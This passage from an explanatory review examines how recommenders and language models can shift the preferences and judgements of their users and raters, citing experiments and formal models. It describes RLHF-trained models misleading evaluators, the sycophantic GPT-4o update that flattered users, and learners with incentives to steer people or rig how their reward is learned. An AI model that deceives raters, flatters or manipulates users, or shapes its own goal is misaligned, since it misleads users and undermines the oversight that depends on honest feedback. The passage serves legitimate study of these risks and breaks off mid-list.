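Here p is A's share of the feed. The first two terms pull the user back towards a slight personal leaning of 0.1. The last term is the effect of exposure. It adds 0.1 if the whole feed is A, subtracts 0.1 if it is all B and adds nothing if the feed is split equally. The number b sets how sharply the recommender favours the style that is ahead. The recommender ignores the user when b = 0, and when b = 1 it makes A's share of the feed equal to the user's chance of picking A.

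The user stops changing when new x equals x, which happens when x = 0.1 + (2p − 1). Starting from x = 0.1, the user ends up here:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final x | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| A's share of the feed | 50% | 55% | 98.7% |
| User's chance of picking A | 52.5% | 55% | 74.5% |

For small x, 2p − 1 is about bx/2, so each round of exposure adds about 0.05bx to the user's lead for A, while forgetting removes 0.1x. The two effects are equal at b = 2, which is the tipping point. At b = 1, exposure replaces half of what the user forgets, and the lead settles at twice the personal leaning. At b = 4, exposure adds twice what the user forgets, so the lead grows, and it stops growing only because a feed can't be more than 100% A.

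The growth is gradual. With b = 4, the chance of picking A is 59% after ten rounds and 67% after 20.

A sharp recommender can also amplify a mood that runs against the user's own taste. Suppose a second user has the same leaning towards A as the first and differs only in where they start. They join in an unusual mood, at x = −0.2, with a 45% chance of picking A. With b = 1, this user drifts back and ends with a 55% chance of picking A, like the first user. With b = 4, they move further from A, to x = −0.83, and pick it only 30% of the time.

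### Loops with nothing to stop them

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analysed what happens when nothing pulls the user back. In their simulations, a click on an item raises the user's interest in it by δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. If the chance of a click is q, the expected change is

qδ − (1 − q)δ = δ(2q − 1)

This has the same form as the exposure term in the small model. Without forgetting, interest in an item can move arbitrarily far from its starting point, which the researchers call degeneracy. Degeneracy is weak if interest makes ever larger swings but may return in between, and strong if interest moves away permanently.

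One study simulated five recommenders, each showing a user five items at a time. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests narrowed them faster than two systems that had to learn them by trial and error. Only a system that picked the items whose appeal grew most with each click was faster. Random recommendations were slowest, but still moved the user's interests away from their starting point. Better predictions therefore didn't protect users from narrowing in this model. Adding some random choices didn't reliably help either, because they could lead the system to the items whose appeal grew fastest. A steady supply of new items did help, so that the system showed each one only a limited number of times.

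Interest runs away only when δ is positive, although the paper states that it does so for every item in the simulation. The researchers drew δ evenly from −0.01 to 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowers interest, as if the user were getting bored. Interest in those items tends to return to zero. The main result still holds because the recommenders mostly served items with positive δ.

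Curmei and colleagues object to models of this kind because nobody's interest in a type of content is infinite, and their own three models all keep tastes within limits. The disagreement is largely about forgetting, which played the same part in the earlier example of a wearer adapting to a device. With forgetting, a loop may double a slight preference or turn it into a strong one, depending on b and on how strongly exposure affects tastes, and theory alone can't determine either value.

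### Perfect predictions of a taste the system made

At each end point in the table, the recommender could predict exactly how often its user would pick A. With b = 4, it could forecast a 74.5% chance of A, and the user would pick A 74.5% of the time. A developer checking the forecasts against new data would find nothing wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. If θ is the model and D(θ) the data that people produce once it is in use, there are two ways for a model to be the best, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out:

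- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would fit D(θ) better. Retraining on the data it caused gives the same model back.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would itself cause.

Ordinary retraining takes the latest data as given in each round, so it searches for a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when it settles on one with nearly the lowest possible error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any algorithm that eventually does as well, on average, as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. Stability is therefore quite easy to reach, and reaching it is weak evidence that the system has left its users' tastes alone.

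Stability doesn't guarantee a good result even for the platform. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on the worst possible model. For example, suppose a platform promotes a style with effort θ, between 0 and 1. The effort costs ½θ² and earns θ times users' interest. That interest is 0.75θ, because users come to like what they see promoted. Each time the platform retrains, it treats current interest as fixed, so its best effort equals that interest. Starting from θ = 1, interest is 0.75, so effort drops to 0.75. Interest then drops to 0.56, and both shrink towards zero. Once interest has adjusted, profit is 0.25θ², so retraining drives it from 0.25 towards zero.

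The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes retraining methods that limit how much the model changes each time, much like the slow decoders that helped people control a cursor with their forearms. These methods make it easier for the system to reach a stable state, but don't show whether that state is good.

Prediction error can even be lowest for the system that changed people most. For a user who picks A with probability q, the average squared error of a perfect forecast is q(1 − q). That is about 0.25 for the users at b = 0 and b = 1, and 0.19 for the user at b = 4. A developer comparing the three systems would conclude that the one at b = 4 had learned its users' tastes best, when it had made them easier to predict. Whether training can push a system to do this on purpose depends on what the training rewards, which a later section discusses.

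### What field experiments find

Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens that found the films people rated became less varied over time, and a study of Facebook that found users' own choices limited the political views they saw more than the algorithm did. Curmei and colleagues note that audits of real systems have not found the strong polarization that theoretical models imply.

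Randomized experiments offer better evidence, because they compare people who differ only in the feed they receive. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) gave some Spotify users podcast recommendations based on their music and gave others the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personalization increased podcast listening by 29%. It made the average listener's podcasts about 11.5% less varied but increased variety across all listeners by about 6%. This fits the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, in which recommending popular items made users most alike. The experiment doesn't show whether personalization makes people more alike than they would be with no recommendations.

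The personalized recommendations also affected what people played from parts of the app that the experiment left unchanged. Listeners may have acquired new tastes, or they may equally have learned that a podcast existed and gone back for the next episode.

Most of the recent experiments have measured political opinions rather than tastes in music or film. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarization did not change significantly.

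Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The team included Chaney and Stewart, who had simulated the feedback loop eight years earlier. For four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they built a YouTube-like video site and either balanced its real recommendations or tilted them towards one political side. The tilt had only limited effects on people's policy views.

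Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found that changing people's feeds changed their political attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Moving hostile political posts up or down changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by a little over two points out of 100. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, but their feelings about the parties did not change significantly.

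These results support the basic assumption that exposure can change people's stated opinions, but not the runaway growth in the more extreme simulations. They can't rule out slow growth. In the small model with b = 4, a user's chance of picking A eventually rises from 52.5% to 74.5%, but it reaches only about 59% after ten rounds. A round has no set length in the model. If it is a day, a seven-week experiment would detect most of the change, but if it is a month, the experiment would probably fail to detect it.

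The experiments also lack a good measure of taste before exposure. GroupLens' *ml belief 2024 README* describes a dataset that could help. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the MovieLens homepage asked users to predict how they would rate films they had not seen. The dataset also includes users' ratings and the recommendations they received, so researchers can compare what users expected with how they rated the films after watching. But MovieLens shows its own predicted rating when a user hovers over a title, so users' expectations may already have shifted towards those predictions.

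The 2026 experiment on X also suggests why switching an algorithm off can appear to do nothing. People who went from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so the activists' posts stayed in their feeds. In the small model, a user at x = 1.07 who is switched to an even feed loses half of the acquired preference in about seven rounds. If the accounts the user now follows keep the feed at 80% A, x falls only to 0.7, and the user still picks A 67% of the time. A researcher who assumes the chronological feed reflects the user's unaltered taste would underestimate how much the algorithm had changed it.

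## What is known about language models and the people who rate them

A recommender picks from films and songs that already exist, while a language model writes new replies for raters to judge after each round of training. When the raters' judgments change, the cause may be the new replies, the raters' experience of earlier ones, or their instructions.

### Rounds of rating

Anthropic's weekly rounds in 2022 were an early example of a common practice. Lambert counts 14 stages in the data collection for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, and Meta has since retrained its chat characters in rounds too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. For each update, it trained the model further with a mixture of reward signals, including whether users liked the replies.

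Raters also learn what the developer wants. The written instructions cover many special cases, and in a typical contract the developer and the data vendor spend the first weeks settling what counts as a good answer. Lambert expects developers to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones, and hopes the later ones will improve the model most. The most valuable data therefore come from the raters with the most exposure to both the chatbot and the instructions. The discarded batches may be the only record of how those raters judged before that exposure.

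Revising the instructions can hide the effects of other changes. Suppose a developer tells raters to stop rewarding length and, in the same week, switches to a model that writes shorter replies. If raters then pick the longer reply in 50% of pairs instead of 65%, either change could be responsible. Meta kept its guidelines nearly constant while its reward model's accuracy fell, so new instructions probably don't explain that drop.

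Lambert also mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a message should also compare the replies. Someone who has just stated an opinion may favour the reply that agrees with it. Training on such choices can make a model sycophantic, so that it flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of the truth. Having someone else compare the replies might help, but it makes long conversations impractical because the next message depends on which reply was chosen.

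### Graders who find their criteria as they go

Instructions assume that someone knows in advance what a good reply is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models try to work this out. The model had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The participants had up to 40 minutes to mark outputs as good or bad and define criteria for automatic tests.

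Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria after seeing kinds of error they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for instance, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant became unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers called this criteria drift.

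Participants who added a criterion after noticing a new error seem to have learned something. Loosening the proper-noun rule was different, because it moved the standard towards what the model already did. The participants may have decided that the original rule was unreasonable, or they may have got used to the outputs. A second group that saw better outputs could have helped show which explanation was right, but the study didn't include one.

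Comparing replies in pairs cancels out the effect of a rater becoming stricter overall, but not this kind of drift, because reinterpreting a criterion can change which reply wins. Suppose reply A lists two proper nouns and one common noun, all well described, and reply B lists a single proper noun. B wins under the strict rule, and A wins under the looser one. If half the picks were made before the change and half after, a Bradley-Terry model will score the two replies as equally good, although the rater never judged them equal.

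Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria for judging outputs before judging some. Nine people and mostly one task are limited evidence for such a strong claim, but the study does show that a model's outputs changed people's answers. The participants' grades did not change the model, because they were used to help choose automatic tests and not to retrain it. Some of the inconsistency that researchers have found in existing rating datasets may be criteria drift, since a rater can apply different rules to the first and fiftieth outputs.

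### Evaluators' errors before and after training

Raters can also make more mistakes because training has made the outputs harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program. The readers saw a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

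The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the errors. They trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from earlier readers' judgements and once with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The reward for programs came from simple automatic tests.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
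|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier readers' judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share that were correct barely changed. In the top row, evaluators were then wrong more than half the time.

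The same evaluators made more errors on one set of outputs than on the other, and they spent about as long on both. Wen and colleagues describe this as a weakening of people's ability to evaluate, but the experiment doesn't show that the people changed. The items changed, which is one of the four explanations for a changed answer. For the question-answering models, people's answers also changed the learner, because the reward came from earlier judgements and votes.

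Later work has cast doubt on how typical the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the question-answering task. The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the passage. The training could therefore hardly reward a model for being right.

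They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had slipped to about 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall. The original result therefore seems to have depended on other details of the setup as well as the missing text.

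A companion post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that real raters often lack time to check a long source. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result.

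The error rates in the table are sound measurements of how people judged these particular models, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models. Researchers still rely on the result, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats it as the earlier finding closest to its own.

### When users' approval became a reward

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can go wrong in this way, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users. Unlike paid raters, users have no instructions and no duty to check anything.

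On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version had an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, as well as more recent data and changes to its memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

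A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply one point above an agreeable one, and each of two new signals scores the agreeable reply two points above the candid one. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight, the candid reply still leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If both get 20%, the sum becomes

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

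and training now favours the agreeable reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out more general conditions under which preference data tilt the reward and then the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. The automated evaluations looked good, although none tracked sycophancy specifically, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The user test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had supplied the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

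In this episode, people's ratings changed the model. It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI's assessment was early and covered several changes made at once. The episode is not evidence that the model changed its users' tastes, and a few days gave it little time to do so.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users tire of flattery. But the longer a company waits before asking users if they are satisfied, the more time the chatbot has to change what satisfies them.

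### Liking less, wanting more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of longer exposure. The study recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

The researchers varied the chatbot's behavior with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. They could strengthen, weaken or reverse the pattern. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and tried to build a friendship. At the other, it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions for the whole study, and to either personal topics or debates about government policy.

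Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer taste good. Participants rated each conversation out of 100, which measured liking directly. After the first conversation, they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the friendly versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people liking the cold chatbots more. The friendly versions never had a reliable lead in helpfulness.

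Measures of wanting moved the other way. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, and those with friendly versions scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose in every group, and faster with the friendlier versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, people who had used the friendly versions also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points after adjustment for their intentions at the start. A single conversation had no reliable effect on these intentions a month later.

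It is unclear how much the fall in liking reflects a change in pleasure. Each participant used only one version of the chatbot, so they may have gradually come to treat it as the standard for an ordinary conversation. Scores for warm and cold chatbots would then converge even if people enjoyed them as much as before. The mood ratings suggest a real loss of pleasure, since friendly chatbots improved people's moods less as the month went on, but these were self-ratings too.

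The rise in intentions is better evidence of a changed preference, because participants answered that question before and after the study and it concerned AI companions in general. But people may not act on their intentions. In the researchers' behavioural test, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation, where the rate works out at about 28%. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the long or short study, and the share who said goodbye did not differ reliably overall between the friendly and cold versions.

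Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. They classed the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. That figure means little by itself, because chance would put about a quarter of people in each group. A more informative figure is their estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, or about 4 percentage points. The friendly versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health over the month.

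The study shows only how a chatbot changed people. Some versions could draw on earlier conversations, but nobody retrained the model on the participants' ratings. If a developer had done so, ratings from the first day would have rewarded friendliness nearly three times as strongly as ratings from the twentieth. A reward based on participants' wanting could have favoured friendliness even as their pleasure faded.

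### Borrowed words

People also pick up habits from chatbots without meaning to. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) searches ordinary speech for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts. The researchers kept only conversations that a classifier judged unscripted, because ChatGPT might have helped write a script.

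Researchers estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They weighted these words so that the combined frequency closely matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the difference between the actual frequency of "delve" and the combined frequency after the release.

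| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the estimate | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| General sample | 9% above | 35% below |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology, and in education it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Other words besides "delve" also spread. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a clear margin.

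A preregistered experiment tested whether talking to a chatbot could cause this. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

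Because the researchers chose the chatbot's words at random, existing habits cannot explain the difference. The chatbot changed what people said and, to a lesser extent, which word they picked as the better label. The effect may not last, since the test came only minutes after the game. The experiment did not test whether people who have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary also rate its replies more highly.

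Speakers later used "delve" less, possibly because it had become known as a sign of AI writing. They could also have been following OpenAI's newer models, just as they had followed earlier models when their use of the word rose. The newer models use "delve" much less, and when they edit text they now use it less often than people do. Yakura and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was reacting to the word's reputation, which would mean that people and models influenced each other, but their data trace only the effect on speakers.

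### Beliefs that return to their source

If a chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, users may mistake the repetition for independent support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this could eventually lock a whole population into a false belief.

In their model, users and a chatbot all try to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements, reports a belief to the chatbot and hears back the chatbot's combined view. The chatbot discounts each user's confidence by a factor a, and each user discounts the chatbot's by a factor b. With n users, one extra unit of confidence in every user adds n × a units to the chatbot, and that adds

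n × a × b

units to every user on the way back. Everyone counts this as new evidence, though it is partly their own opinion.

With 100 users and both factors at 0.09, the product is 0.81. The echo shrinks to 12% of its size after ten round trips, and beliefs converge on the truth. With both factors at 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the echo grows almost sevenfold. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so it can't keep up, and errors from the first few measurements become permanent. The tipping point is a product of 1. (As printed, the theorem is about users' private estimates, which always converge on the truth. It must be meant for their combined beliefs.)

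Whether real chatbots are past that point depends on how they pool opinions. The product rises with the number of users only if the chatbot counts each user as additional evidence. If it averaged their opinions instead, giving each a weight of 1/n, the product would be b, and lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Outside evidence also matters, and the researchers point out that people check facts and that models can learn from sources other than users' opinions.

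They also ran a simulation in which 100 artificial users, each played by a small language model, repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised all their views. On four controversial topics from Reddit, the users' opinions always clustered near one extreme. Both the users and the authority changed, but no people took part, and the researchers told the artificial users how much to trust the authority.

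Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a set of about 838,000 real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT's models. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

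Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two did so reliably. They call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

A new version of a chatbot could change what users write just by replying differently, even if it had learned nothing from them. The WildChat data are therefore weak evidence that chatbots change what people say, and they do not show that people's earlier messages shaped the new versions. The analysis also measures how varied users' topics are, and people can raise fewer topics without changing their minds about any of them.

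None of these studies follows the same raters from their ratings to a retrained model and back to their later judgements. Anthropic ran this loop in its weekly rounds but did not separately measure the workers' standards.

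## When training rewards the learner for changing people

The friendly style of the chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested changed what people said they wanted, but this was a side effect that nobody had trained the chatbots to produce. If a developer had trained them on the ratings people gave weeks later, any behaviour that made people easier to please would have raised the ratings, and training would have made that behaviour more common. The learner would then have had an incentive to change people. "Incentive" here means only that changing people raises the ratings that training maximises, and doesn't imply a motive.

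### Two evenings of television

Suppose a streaming service recommends one programme on each of two evenings, and the viewer rates each out of 10. A drama always gets 6. The first quiz show gets 5, but watching it makes the viewer like quiz shows more, so the next one gets 9.

| First evening | Second evening | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | Drama | 6 + 6 | 12 |
| Drama | Quiz show | 6 + 5 | 11 |
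| Quiz show | Drama | 5 + 6 | 11 |
| Quiz show | Quiz show | 5 + 9 | 14 |

If training scores each recommendation only on the next rating, the learner does best by recommending dramas on both evenings. Changing the viewer's taste would cost a point on the first evening, and the gain on the second would not count. If training scores the total, two quiz shows are best. In between, a developer can count the second rating at a fraction γ of its value. The quiz shows then win when

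5 + 9γ > 6 + 6γ

which means when γ is above one third.

Now suppose the first quiz show gets a rating of 7 instead of 5. Even the short-sighted learner recommends it, and the viewer's taste changes as before. But this change is a side effect, because the learner would make the same choice if the viewer's taste were fixed. With the original ratings, by contrast, the far-sighted learner would recommend dramas to a viewer with a fixed taste. Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly, to cover any case where every best policy changes people compared with doing nothing, so their definition includes side effects like this one.

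Scoring only the next answer does not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust in the site later, so training on immediate reward favours it, while training over a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. However, a longer horizon also lets the learner discover slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit over many visits, so no single horizon removes every incentive for harmful influence.

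### How short-sighted training can become far-sighted

Developers may also believe that their training is short-sighted when it isn't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data that its own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender might make clicks easier to predict by driving away moderate readers or changing the interests of those who stay. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads drivers to crash less often.

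Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, however much it trained. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the score stays the same.

To test this, they had a learner play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. On each turn it either cooperated or defected, with these rewards:

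| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last turn | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last turn | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current turn, but it lowers the reward on the next turn by a full point. Cooperating is therefore like showing the first quiz show, because both give up a little reward now to make later rewards larger. The researchers trained the learner on the current reward alone, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

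They then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learner's settings. It trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the rewards had not changed. At each comparison, a copy that had been cooperating scored 0 and one that had been defecting scored −0.5, so the cooperators survived. Selection therefore depended on delayed effects that played no part in each copy's own training.

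Cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every turn, before a delayed benefit could arrive. The researchers suggest that a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated last turn, so it tends to be in a better position already. They found support for this in a simpler learner that had no selection step and kept a running estimate of what each move earned. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats its last move mostly receives 0 for repeated cooperation or −0.5 for repeated defection, so it can miss the advantage of defecting.

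The researchers also simulated a news recommender that tried to predict clicks. In the simulation, showing a reader an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less. Population-based training made the predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. Once accuracy passed about 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Because the researchers built in the effect of articles on interests, the simulation provides little evidence about how changeable real readers are, but it does show that a method for improving predictions can increase how much readers' interests change.

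Moving learners between separate environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely removed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

Repeated retraining can have the same effect as selection. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one video at a time based on how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session, as they say YouTube's did in 2016. Such a system never plans a sequence, but the two-evening example shows how it can still arrive at one. Suppose the recommender always shows a drama on the second evening. A first-evening drama then leads to a total of 12 and a first-evening quiz show to 11, so it picks the drama. Occasionally it tries something else, and a quiz show that follows another quiz show gets 9. After one retraining, it follows any quiz show with another. After the next, it predicts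 a total of 14 for a first-evening quiz show, so it picks the quiz show and starts changing the viewer's taste.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this process reaches the best long-term policy if the predictions are accurate enough. Real predictions are often poor, users change for other reasons, and platforms rearrange their lists to add variety, so the effect may be much weaker in practice.

Developers may also select versions by hand, as OpenAI did when a user test helped persuade it to release the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a company runs such tests for long enough and builds on the winner, it will favour versions that users have come to like, even if it trained every version on a fixed reward model. It is unknown whether this selection has a noticeable effect.

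### Choosing whom to ask

A learner that is still working out its goal can also have an incentive to influence which goal it ends up with. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed learners that pursue a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a score) while still learning it. They defined a learning process as a rule that turns the full record of the learner's actions and observations into probabilities for different reward functions.

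In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will earn 10 points if the goal is banking and 1 point if it is medicine. The effect that the choice of parent can have depends on what the child knows beforehand.

| The child knows that | Choice of parent changes the expected goal | Choice of parent can change the actual goal | The process is |
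|---|---|---|---|
| the mother will say banker and the father doctor | yes | yes | riggable |
| each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | no | yes | unriggable but influenceable |
| both will give the same answer, but not which | no | no | uninfluenceable |

In the first case, the child does best by asking the mother but learns nothing from her reply. In the last case, the parents' agreement has already settled the goal, and asking only tells the child what it is.

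To define these terms exactly, let h be a complete record, π the learner's policy and e(h) the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the sum over all records

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions R from the facts about the world, μ, alone, such that

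P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all the worlds the learner considers possible. The record then matters only as evidence about which world the learner is in.

Even when a learning process is unriggable, an agent can still gain by changing its goal. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that reverses the goal but not the side. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

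Riggable processes have worse problems. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career turns out to be the goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking the father would score one point more under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a version in which both parents would say "doctor". An agent that had asked neither parent gave the two goals equal weight. The agent learned to go straight for the banker's money without asking. It earned 4.9 points under that equal weighting, but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it.

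Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and one theorem gives a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one. The goals in that uninfluenceable process can be odd, and in the case of the two independent parents, one of them is one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's. A second theorem concerns policies that are certain to earn less than some alternative under every goal the process could produce. A process is riggable exactly when some consistent relabelling of its goals would make such a policy the best one. Both theorems assume a fixed number of steps and a learner that knows the relevant probabilities, so they describe ideal learners rather than what a particular chatbot will do.

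A process that learns from live human answers is hard to make uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A person's answer depends partly on what the learner showed them earlier, so a learner that takes its goal from the latest answer has helped to set that goal.

Live answers can still be evidence about something the learner cannot change, such as what the person wanted before the first session. The learner would then need a correct model of how its behaviour has affected those answers. If the model is wrong, the learner can get more reward by steering people into situations where the error favours it. Armstrong and colleagues propose using the goal people would have given if the learner had followed some default policy.

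A simpler option is to stop collecting feedback for a while. Standard RLHF does this by keeping the reward model fixed within each round, so the chatbot can't raise its score during that round by changing its raters. But the reward model's mistakes then remain until the next round. Developers collect live feedback so that people can change the system's goal, which also gives the system an incentive to influence those people.

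### Which version of a person should decide

Even a developer who knew exactly how a person would change would still have to choose which of that person's preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this choice. A Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, describes a world that moves between states as an agent acts, with a fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

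- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the learner's possible actions
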